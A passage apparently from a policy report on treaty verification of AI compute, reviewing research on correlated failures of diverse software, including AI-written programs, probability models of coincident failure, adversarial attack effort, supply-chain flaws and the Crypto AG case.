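For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. The average excess was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Edge cases seem to make the programs' failures more alike, but less than these figures suggest, because the measure grows with the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests get the maximum score, which is 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with 20.6. As a share of the maximum, the averages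 are roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases.

The researchers then simulated voting by groups of three and five. Their main measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the improvement that voting achieved divided by the improvement it would have achieved if failures had been independent:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of the members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of the members).

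Reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 with voting among three and 0.91 with voting among five. Effectiveness, the share of the possible gain that voting captured, was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so adding two programs barely raised it.

| Source of the three programs | Effectiveness when all share it | Effectiveness when at least two differ |
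|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered most. With five programs from one model, effectiveness was 0.24. Effectiveness also varied a good deal between pairs of models. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs did slightly worse than using a single program. This suggests that a treaty body could gain something by measuring which models fail differently, but little by asking one model for the same program in five languages.

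Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most shared the basic fault of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. In another, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they counted through a range step by step when they could have calculated the result directly. Four models wrote 209 of these programs.

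The study did not include the largest models of its time, and the stronger models in it had more distinctive failures, so better models might do better than 0.44. They would also leave fewer failures to mask. But contest problems have short, precise specifications with one right answer, and the study describes them as a best case for independence. The statement of a treaty rule would probably leave more room for shared misreadings.

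### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models fall short of the independence it requires. They disagree mostly about the standard of comparison, since their data are rather similar. Applying Nogueira and colleagues' formula to the failure counts implied by Ron and colleagues' figures gives an effectiveness of about 0.37, a little below the 0.43 for contest problems.

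Ron and colleagues compare an average trio with an average single program, the comparison Les Hatton recommended in 1997. Nogueira and colleagues compare the trio with independent programs and with the best single model. No combination in their study beat that model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair reached 0.97. In Ron and colleagues' study, no trio could have beaten the best programs, because 27 of them never failed.

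A buyer who can identify the best program should use it rather than have several programs vote. Identifying it took a million tests and a trusted reference program in one study, and a set of checked human solutions in the other. Inspectors who lack these have more reason to care about how the average program performs, and voting has some value for them. But neither study justifies multiplying the miss rates of AI-written monitoring programs together to estimate how often they would all miss the same problem.

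### Pairing human and AI programs

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, 2026) tested whether programs written by people and by AI models fail differently enough for pairing them to improve reliability. They took three small mathematical tasks from an online programming judge, for which thousands of people had submitted solutions before AI coding tools became common, and had 14 models write programs for the same tasks in C, C++, Java and Pascal. They then paired programs and counted a failure only when both were wrong, which is closer to how stacked verification works than voting is.

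*Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs* (Campos, 2026), a talk by one of the study's authors, describes a collection of 19,070 human programs and 49,500 AI programs after filtering. Pairs of one human and one AI program often did better than all-human or all-AI pairs. Pairing AI programs written in different languages could also help. But the gains depended on the task. Among very reliable programs, AI pairs improved more than human pairs on one task but less on another.

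The result for mixed pairs is the most encouraging for a treaty, since one party could write its software by hand while another used AI. But the evidence comes from only three short tasks, and Campos is also an author of the study with Nogueira, so the two studies do not come from entirely separate teams. Almeida and colleagues also note that their human programs do not represent current practice, in which people increasingly write code with AI. A government that wanted unaided human code would have to require it and find a way to check for it.

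### Asking for an independent check

In all three experiments, each program was written from scratch to a specification. Developers often instead show an AI model an existing program and ask for a second way to check its results. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, tested this practice after a failure in his own work. His software compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit and computed seven counts in two ways, with a Python script and with database queries. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong.

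The worst error was in the number of objects that one catalogue lists as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both methods gave 932, and Rovai's later corrections reduced it to 220. Both had imported the same list of status codes and treated every code missing from the list as "in orbit", but some of the missing codes mark only a docking. For example, one catalogue ends its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with its target vehicle, and the other records its landing, so the software wrongly reported a contradiction.

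Rovai then asked three AI models to write an independent check of this count. Of the 75 programs they wrote, 72 reproduced the wrong figure. When he included the catalogue's definitions of the codes in the prompt, 29 of 30 still reproduced it. The models could see the existing code, and reusing a definition is normally good practice, so this result does not show how they would behave with a specification alone. The experiment also covered only one piece of software and one family of errors.

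Tests written by AI may have a similar weakness. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the errors of AI-written test checkers cluster tightly, while human errors spread widely. If a state had AI write both its monitoring software and the acceptance tests, the tests could therefore miss the same cases as the software. If all the parties' programs imported one agreed table of which chips to count, an error in the table would appear in every result, regardless of who wrote the rest of the code.

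## Probability models of shared failure

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson's experiment, presents a mathematical model in which some inputs are harder than others. This difference in difficulty explains why programs do not fail independently even when their programmers work separately.

In the model, each demand x arrives with some probability Q(x), which depends on how people use the system. Eckhardt and Lee also treat the program as a random draw from all the programs that someone might write for the task, some more likely than others. They define θ(x) as the probability that a program drawn this way fails on demand x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. If 1,000 teams wrote the program and 20 of their programs failed on a given demand, its difficulty would be about 0.02.

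The chance that a single program fails on a random demand is the average difficulty:

E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

Now suppose that two teams each write a program without any contact. The model treats these as two independent draws, so on any fixed demand x both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Since nobody knows which demand will arrive, this also has to be averaged over all demands:

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²].

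The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − E[θ]², and therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the term E[θ]². The variance term is zero if every demand that can occur is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. So when demands differ in difficulty, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than the multiplication predicts.

For example, suppose that θ is 0.001 on 99% of demands and 0.5 on the other 1%. A single program fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. Two programs fail together with probability 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025. This is about 70 times the probability if failures were independent, which would be 0.00599², or about 0.000036.

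Nearly all of these joint failures happen on the hard demands. If one program fails, there is an 83% chance that the demand was hard, so the chance that the other program also fails rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

Eckhardt and Lee warn that low difficulty does not imply independence, because dependence comes only from variation in difficulty across demands. Programs that almost never fail can still be strongly dependent if their few failures fall on the same demands. Programs that failed half the time on every demand would be independent.

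The result is more discouraging because the model assumes perfect separation between the teams, so that for any given demand, one program's failure gives no information about whether the other fails. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) remark in *Modelling software design diversity* that even supporters of design diversity might regard this separation as an unreachable ideal. Two teams that receive the same faulty specification are not perfectly separated, and their programs would probably do worse than the formula predicts.

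Adding more versions helps less than it would if they failed independently, even when an alarm from any one version is enough. With the difficulties in the example, three versions would all fail on about 1.3 demands in 1,000, and six versions on about 1.6 in 10,000. If failures were independent, six versions would all fail on about five demands in 100 trillion. Each extra version only halves the shared failures, because almost all that remain are on demands that half of all versions get wrong.

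Majority voting does even worse here. When half of all programs get a demand wrong, the majority is wrong half the time, however many programs vote. The failure rate therefore falls from 0.6% to 0.5% and stays there. If more than half of all programs fail on some demand, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that demand more likely. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely. In their main example, which is milder, 98.98% of demands cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. They calculated that reaching a failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five if programs failed independently.

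### Methods that find different cases hard

The Eckhardt–Lee model applies to teams that work separately but draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B. On a fixed demand x, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over demands gives

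P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. If the two difficulty functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance of θ and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

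Suppose method B has the same two levels of difficulty as in the earlier example, but a different 1% of demands is hard for it. The joint failure rate is then 0.98 × 0.001² + 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.000011. That is less than a third of the 0.000036 expected if failures were independent, and less than 1/200 of the rate for two programs written by the same method.

If the methods share more than 1% of their hard demands, the programs lose their advantage over independence and fail together more often than independent ones would. If they share 10%, the joint failure rate rises to about 0.00026, seven times the independent value. That is still almost ten times lower than the rate from using one method twice. A treaty body could therefore gain a lot from using different methods, but it would not be justified in multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often they fail together.

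Mixing methods is a good choice for a buyer with no reason to prefer either one. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θA θB] can be no larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of the joint failure rates for two A programs and two B programs. Two teams using the same method get none of this benefit. A second vendor in another country is better than a second team at home only if that vendor finds different cases hard.

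Applying this to verification layers requires identifying which violations each layer is likely to miss. A power meter and a network tap probably tend to miss different kinds of hidden computation inside a data centre. But neither would detect a model being trained on scattered consumer devices, so that demand has a difficulty close to 1 for both and could account for most of their joint misses.

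Littlewood and colleagues point out that a second method can be very different from the first and still be a bad choice because its programs are poor. If method B's programs fail on 60% of the demands that are hard for method A, pairing the methods does worse than using A twice, even if B's programs fail mostly on other demands. Conversely, two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can make a better pair than the two best methods. Choosing a good pair requires knowing how often each method fails on each type of demand, which developers seldom know.

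The benefit of using different methods also depends on how the system combines its versions. Littlewood and Miller proved that spreading the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods is best when any one version can raise the alarm and the methods are otherwise equally good. With five versions and three methods, for example, a two-two-one split is better than three-one-one. They found no simple rule for majority voting among three versions, where using different methods can make the result worse.

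Negative covariance has been found in data, but hardly in a form a designer could use. Littlewood and colleagues report it from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. They call the case rather contrived, and establishing it took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, more than anyone building a real system will have.

They also apply the argument to functional diversity. Measuring different physical quantities is a good defence against sensors failing for the same reason, but the people who write the software to interpret the readings may still find the same situations hard. By their argument, a claim that functionally different systems fail almost independently therefore needs positive evidence.

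Hardware can fail together for a similar reason. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) builds on a model by R. P. Hughes in which operating environments take the place of demands. An emergency cooling system might have two identical pumps, either of which is enough. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing in every environment, both fail 1% of the time. If instead pumps of that type always fail in one environment in ten and never in the others, both fail 10% of the time and the second pump adds no protection. Pumps from another manufacturer might help, even with nominally the same design, because a different testing regime would have removed different weaknesses.

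Engineers often summarise this kind of dependence with the β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, the others fail too from a common cause. Littlewood cites published estimates between 0.07 and 0.4. His example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 times. If the components failed independently, each could fail 18 times in 1,000. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each could fail only about five times in 1,000.

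### Averages and particular pairs

Both models describe averages over all the programs that developers might have written, while a treaty body would own particular programs. An invented example by Littlewood and colleagues illustrates the difference. It has four possible programs and five demands. One demand makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four demands, here called P, Q, R and S, make up 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.45% and 0.05% of use.

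| Program | Chance that a team writes it | Demands on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | P and R |
| 2 | 20% | Q and R |
| 3 | 40% | Q and R |
| 4 | 30% | S |

On average, a single program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, but no possible pair has that joint failure rate. In 42% of cases, one team writes program 4 and the other does not, so the two programs never fail together. In 46% of cases, both programs fail on exactly the same demands, so the second program gives no extra protection. In the remaining 12%, they fail together only on demand R. A buyer with one pair cannot tell from the average which case applies.

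Diversity may reduce the risk of a very unreliable system by more than it reduces the average failure rate. In another hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the average failure rate, but the rate that a buyer can be 99% confident the system won't exceed falls by a factor of ten. This would happen if the better programs shared the same few faults, while the extra faults in bad programs caused failures on different demands.

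### Attempts to measure difficulty

Measuring a difficulty function directly requires many programs written for the same task. Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, report one such measurement, using the first releases of around 3,000 programs from an archive of solutions to mathematical problems. The programs all addressed the same fairly simple problem with two inputs. About 10% of them failed on the easiest demand (θ = 0.1012) and about 23% on the hardest (θ = 0.2282).

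Bishop and Strigini show that the ratio of these two figures limits how far joint failures can exceed the independent value, whatever mix of demands the system meets. If the hardest demand is k times as difficult as the easiest, an average pair fails together at most (k + 1)²/(4k) times as often as independence predicts. Here k is 2.25, so joint failures on this problem could exceed the independent value by at most about 17%.

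Such a mild result should not be expected from finished products. These programs were first attempts at a small problem, and at least one program in ten failed on every demand. Good testing brings the difficulty of most demands close to zero, and if it leaves a few hard ones, k becomes very large. In the example with difficulties of 0.001 and 0.5, k is 500 and the limit is about 125 times the independent value. Better programs fail together less often, but multiplying their failure rates can underestimate the joint failure rate by a larger factor.

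If only the hardest demand's difficulty is known, the joint failure rate of an average pair still has a weaker upper limit, which is that difficulty times the failure rate of a single program. If no demand causes more than 5% of possible programs to fail, adding a second program therefore cuts failures at least 20-fold on average.

Bishop and Strigini say these numbers are normally impossible to find for a real system. They tried an indirect estimate for an industrial safety system with two separate shutdown systems. They took an average fault rate from records of 96 industrial control programs and assumed that demands are more difficult when they need more logic to handle. If each shutdown system fails once in 100 demands, they estimate that both fail together on at most 2.5 to 3.8 demands in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the failures were independent. They describe the method as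 unvalidated work in progress, and it leaves out flaws in any specification that the two systems share.

### Why testing cannot confirm independence

If nobody can calculate the dependence between two checks, they can be tested together instead, which works for modest reliability claims. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. A system whose failure probability is exactly 1 in 1,000 gets through n demands without failing with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% when n is about 4,600. A claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands.

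Suppose two verification layers have each passed such a test at the 1 in 1,000 level. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same violation only once in a million times. To confirm this directly with the same confidence, inspectors would need to present about 4.6 million violations to both layers and see no joint miss. At one staged violation a day, testing each layer would take over 12 years, and the joint test would take about 12,600 years. The staged violations would also have to resemble real ones. If the inspectors fixed a fault during the test, a cautious assessor would restart the count.

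Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, extend the point to the very rare failures that concern aircraft designers. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would be expected to run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

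They also show that a long test with no joint failures can mislead. Suppose that three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and the system takes a majority vote. If the programs fail independently, the system will fail about three times in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the programs are independent. The system would then be more than 300 times less reliable than they believed.

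Experiments can therefore refute independence but cannot establish it for very reliable systems. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures only because their programs failed often enough to produce some. Butler and Finelli argue that a more sophisticated model of the dependence has the same problem, because someone would have to verify that it held for failures too rare to observe.

Sorting demands into classes can show testers that two layers fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of violations overall. Tested separately, each misses 2% of ordinary violations but 82% of a special class that makes up a tenth of all violations. Even if the layers are independent within each class, they miss the same violation with probability 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or nearly 7%, rather than the 1% that multiplying the overall rates gives.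 Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators use a calculation like this to limit what a manufacturer may claim. The true figure is probably higher, because demands within a class also differ in difficulty.

### A complex channel paired with a simple one

Butler and Finelli thought that the only solution would be to express a system's failure probability through quantities that people can estimate with moderate testing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, come close to this for one special design with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Channel A is complex and certainly contains faults, while channel B is so simple that it may have none.

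They got the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where one of them had worked on the safety assessment. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would have believed a claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and did much less, so a regulator might accept that it was very probably perfect, even if not certainly.

Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So the system's failure probability is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, and does not depend on which demand arrives today. Given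 pA and pB, the two events are therefore independent, and

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

If channel A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance (pB) that channel B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The two probabilities can be multiplied because pB is not a failure rate. The bound holds even if an imperfect B fails every time A does.

Justifying a small pB is the hard part, and testing alone cannot do it. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains that a program that passes every test may be perfect, or it may just fail extremely rarely. On the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of passed tests would not raise confidence in perfection. Littlewood and Rushby would look for a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a mathematical proof that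 the software meets it, and a clean test record. That is feasible for a device that does one small job, such as sounding an alarm when a reading passes a fixed limit. It is much harder to imagine for software that tries to recognise forbidden training runs from power traces.

The bound also covers only what the two channels do, so they must share little of the equipment around them. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. Airbus uses diverse programs in its flight controls, but this algorithm had no diverse backup. Similarly, a perfect alarm would be useless if it received its readings through a faulty program that also served the complex channel. Littlewood and Rushby also leave out worn-out components, but say the model could easily include them.

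Some dependence also remains in the assessor's beliefs, because nobody knows pA and pB exactly. Evidence that channel A is unreliable may suggest that the whole task is harder than expected, which also makes B's perfection less likely. Suppose an assessor thinks the task is equally likely to be easy, with pA = 0.0002 and pB = 0.002, or hard, with both numbers nine times as large. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 1 in 100,000. But the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, because the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB have a positive covariance.

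Zhao and colleagues note that later work found bounds that do not require the assessor to describe this dependence, but these bounds are more pessimistic. They also replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below a tiny number ε. The bound then becomes ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB, where pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Quasi-perfection is easier to support with test results than perfection, but ε has to be very small. With the figures from the earlier example and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times the bound for true perfection.

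For a treaty, a perfect channel's most valuable property may be that it works whichever demands arrive. pA applies only if demands arrive at random, but a state that knew channel A's weaknesses could choose a violation that A always misses. The bound would then be pB alone, or 1 in 100 in the example.

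## When an opponent chooses the failure

Eckhardt and Lee's model, like most of those that followed it, assumes that demands arrive by chance. An accidental failure happens when ordinary use turns up a demand that exposes a fault, such as when weather or air traffic produces a sensor reading that an aircraft's software handles wrongly. In an adversarial failure, somebody looks for such a demand and presents it on purpose. A state that wants to hide a training run, for example, will search for a violation that every layer misses.

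Suppose that monitoring devices from two vendors share a flaw that makes both fail on one input in a billion. If they process a million random inputs a year, they will fail together about once in 1,000 years, and an engineer worried only about accidents could reasonably ignore the flaw. But a state that knows the input can trigger the failure whenever it wants. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) point out in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* that attackers may be able to buy a copy of a control system to study in their own laboratory. With a copy, even a random search might find the input, since a billion trials at 1,000 a second take less than 12 days. Attackers can also search much more efficiently than that, as researchers do when they craft inputs to fool machine-learning models.

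Let m(x) be the probability that every layer misses violation x. If violations arrived at random, each with probability Q(x), the share that escaped would be Σ Q(x) m(x). But an opponent who knows the layers well chooses x, so the relevant number is the largest m(x) among the violations the opponent can find and carry out. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average pair of programs failed together on only 13 tests in a million, but an opponent would have needed only one of them. Removing most shared flaws makes accidents much rarer but may do nothing against an opponent who knows one that remains. Two layers that never fail on the same input give an opponent no single input that defeats both, even if each layer fails fairly often.

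### Whether probability still applies

Security engineers often object to describing attackers' success with probabilities, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that people once made the same objection about software, since a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. The sequence of failures is still uncertain to an operator, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which bugs remain. Similarly, an attacker may know exactly what he is doing while the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. Probability here measures strength of belief, since nobody can repeat the event and count how often it happens.

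This seems right, but it does not supply the numbers. Littlewood and Strigini say that vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. A treaty violation would resemble the second kind of attack. They recommend using probability mainly to compare designs and to set out an expert's argument so that others can question each step. They also note that the pattern of attacks changes once somebody finds a hole, because intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. The time until the first success may therefore matter more than an average rate.

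Littlewood and Strigini's main example is choosing two intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for hostile activity. As with programming methods, the two best detectors may not make the best pair, so they would measure each detector on each type of attack and choose two that are weak against different types. Attackers control the mix of attacks, so an average over a test set may be a poor guide to how the pair will perform in use.

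The difference can be very large. Layers A and B below are the pair from the earlier example of sorting violations into classes. Layer C has the opposite weakness and a worse overall record.

| | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations missed (90% of the test set) | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| Special violations missed (10% of the test set) | 82% | 82% | 2% |
| All violations missed | 10% | 10% | 16.4% |

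If failures are independent within each class, A and B together miss nearly 7% of the test set, as before. But an opponent would choose a special violation, which escapes both with probability 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. Pairing A with C reduces the opponent's best chance to 0.82 × 0.02, or 1.6%, although C has the worst overall score.

C is still the right choice even if failures are not independent. A pair cannot miss violations of a given class more often than whichever member detects that class better, so A and C together miss at most 2% of either class. Littlewood and Strigini use the same bound for detectors. The bound gives less protection against an opponent who knows which violations within a class are hardest to detect.

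They call this approach "tailored diversity", because each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Keeping development teams apart, or making them use different methods, is easier but leaves to chance whether the layers cover each other's weaknesses. None of the security proposals they reviewed tailored the diversity to particular threats. The data for doing so were also scarce, since tests of intrusion detectors often reported only average scores. One test they cite sorted its results into eight categories of attack, but they thought finer categories might be necessary.

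### What an attack costs

Effort, meaning the money, time or skilled work that an attack takes, is a better measure than failure probability when there is an opponent. Littlewood and Strigini use the example of several servers, any one of which can keep a service running. If each of N servers has its own well-chosen password, guessing all of them takes about N times as much work as guessing one. If all the servers contain the same back door, an attacker who finds it can enter the rest with almost no extra effort. Worse, an attacker might corrupt one server in a way that subverts the whole set, in which case each added server gives the attacker another place to start.

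For a stack of n layers, let c₁ to cₙ be the effort needed to defeat each layer through a flaw of its own, and let s be the effort needed to find and use a flaw that they all share. A cheat who knows these values will choose the route that takes less effort, which is the smaller of c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ and s. If three layers would each take 10 expert-years to defeat separately and a shared flaw would take 12, the cheat needs 12 expert-years instead of 30. Adding three more such layers with the same flaw would raise the effort of defeating them all separately to 60 expert-years, but the cheat would still need only 12.

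Even when layers share no flaw, the effort needed to defeat them all grows much more slowly than their multiplied miss rates suggest. If each independent layer misses one random violation in ten, every added layer cuts the joint miss rate tenfold, but defeating six equally difficult layers takes a determined opponent only about six times the effort of defeating one. Most of the protection then has to come from layers that are each hard to defeat.

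Gashi and colleagues worked out how an attacker's chance of success depends on effort in a system where a motor and its controller exchange messages over three encrypted channels. The equipment acts on whatever at least two of the channels agree on. An attacker who finds one channel's key can read its messages, and one who finds two keys can forge a majority and perhaps cause an accident.

They assume that the attacker has found a shortcut that leaves T equally likely keys for each channel, and can afford to try t of them. Let τ = t/T. If all three channels use the same key, the attacker finds it, and can forge messages, with probability τ. If the keys are different, the attacker should work on one channel until its key turns up and only then start on another. Each wrong guess leaves fewer keys for that channel, so the next guess there is the most likely to succeed. If the first key turns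 up on attempt r, there are t − r attempts left for the second. Adding up the possibilities for any effort up to one complete search gives

P(two keys) = Σ (1/T) × (t − r)/T ≈ τ²/2.

An effort that gives a 20% chance against one shared key therefore gives only a 2% chance against different keys. To get back to 20%, the attacker has to work about three times as hard. An attacker who would accept a 2% chance has to work ten times as hard as against a shared key. But an attacker who wants certainty needs only twice the effort, because that takes two complete searches instead of one. So different keys are best at deterring attackers who would gamble on low odds. They also don't make it easier for an attacker to read the messages, since the best plan for finding one key is the same as before.

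Accidents would be more dangerous to these channels than attacks with the same chance of defeating a single channel. If each channel failed accidentally with a small probability q, independently of the others, a majority would fail with a probability of about 3q², which is six times the attacker's τ²/2 when q = τ. This is because accidents can strike all the channels at once, while an attacker must divide a fixed amount of effort among them.

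The same reasoning applies to a stack in which any single layer can expose a violation, so the attacker has to defeat every layer. With n separate keys, the attacker's chance is about τⁿ/n!, where τ is the attacker's total effort as a fraction of a complete search for one key. Against six keys, an effort that would find one key 20% of the time succeeds about once in 11 million attempts. But an attacker with the resources for three complete searches has an even chance, and six complete searches guarantee success. A small group would therefore have almost no chance of defeating the stack, but a government might manage it.

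This model can treat the keys as independent because they were chosen at random, but flaws in verification layers do not arise randomly. An attacker might learn something about the second layer while working on the first, a case that Gashi and colleagues leave for later study. They found that using different keys strengthens a system that is already reasonably strong but adds very little to a weak one, so they then asked whether buying the channels' encryption from different suppliers would help against more serious flaws.

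### Each extra device can leak

In their supply-chain model, some encryption products on the market have a fatal flaw that the attacker knows about. A supplier might have planted it, or somebody might have discovered it and sold the information. The buyer cannot tell which products are flawed and picks at random. If 5% of products in a large market have such a flaw, the three-channel system has the following risks.

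| Suppliers for the three channels | Chance that the attacker can forge a majority | Chance that the attacker can read at least one channel |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 5% | 9.8% |
| Three | 0.7% | 14.3% |

With two suppliers, one of them provides two of the three channels, so an opponent can still forge a majority by exploiting a flaw in that supplier's product. The other supplier only adds another chance of a leak. Three suppliers make forgery much less likely, but they nearly triple the chance of a leak, from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³).

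Gashi and colleagues calculate when this exchange is worthwhile. If flawed products are rare, using three suppliers reduces the overall risk as long as a forgery would cost the owner more than about twice as much as a leak. If three of the seven products on the market are flawed, a forgery has to be about eight times as costly as a leak. If at least half are flawed, using three suppliers is never better. They conclude that three suppliers are usually the right choice for control systems that sophisticated attackers want to sabotage, because a forged command can cause an expensive accident.

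The gain in detection could be larger for AI verification, where one working device may be enough to expose a violation. If three devices each have a 5% chance of containing a flaw that hides violations, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three have such a flaw is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one device leaks stays at 14%. If the three devices shared one design, both risks would be 5%. Independent flaws therefore make cheating harder to hide but a leak more likely. Cryptographers face a similar tradeoff when they combine protocols.

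Under a treaty, these harms also fall on different rivals. The owner of a motor loses from both forgeries and leaks and can weigh one against the other. In an inspected data centre, the inspecting state suffers if a device misses a violation, and the inspected state suffers if a device leaks. Each state also has a motive to corrupt the devices in its own favour, so the device one side trusts completely may be the one that most worries the other. An inspected state might accept a 14% risk to its secrets only because its rival has to accept similar devices.

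Extra detectors also increase the risk of false alarms. If one device's report is enough to establish a violation, anyone who controls a single device can fabricate one. Gashi and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in a safety system that shuts down a plant when any one channel signals for it. An attacker who has compromised one channel can force a needless shutdown. Requiring two devices to agree would make false accusations harder, but a cheat could then avoid detection by blinding all but one device.

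To reduce the leak risk, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state scan the devices, take apart a random sample, watch their manufacture and physically limit what they transmit and how much. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it hard for the other side to send them all a command at once. But three different designs would need three sets of these checks, which is one argument for a single simple design that both sides have vetted.

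### Crypto AG

Treaty negotiators cannot necessarily avoid this suspicion by buying from a neutral country, as the case of the Swiss company Crypto AG shows. More than 100 countries bought its encryption devices, according to Swissinfo. An internal American history describes how United States intelligence agencies used the company from the 1950s with the consent of its Swedish owner. The American and German intelligence services became its joint owners in 1970, and the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, treats the internal history as authentic, though inaccurate in some details about Switzerland.

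The company exported some "weak" devices, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with realistic effort. According to Swissinfo, only certain customers, including Switzerland, received the secure version, and the spying continued until at least 2018. The Washington Post and the European broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the operation in a joint investigation in February 2020, which DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* summarised.

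Swiss neutrality made Crypto AG more useful to the agencies that owned it. The GPDel observes that companies on Swiss soil benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign services a reason to use them as cover. The Swiss state did not protect the company's customers either. In autumn 1993, its foreign intelligence service learned who owned the company, and it collected technical details so that it could break the weak devices too. It later received this information with American consent. When the federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, the intelligence service told them it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company, and the police closed the case without establishing who owned it.

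GPDel found that Crypto AG had never supplied weak devices to the Swiss authorities. It stresses that the authorities could inspect the devices and even influence their design, and it thinks this is possible only when a supplier develops and builds its products in Switzerland. It concludes that the federal government can obtain secure encryption only from a domestic industry. Two rival states buying the same monitoring device could not both follow this advice.

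Splitting customers among several builders limits what an intelligence service gains by infiltrating one of them. If Crypto AG's 100 customers had been split evenly among five unconnected manufacturers, control of one manufacturer would have exposed about 20 of them. But a layered regime would not divide its equipment this way. If every data centre has devices from the same three builders, a service that infiltrates one builder can collect secrets from every data centre. The extra builders make an infiltration less useful only for hiding violations, because the other two devices could still report them.

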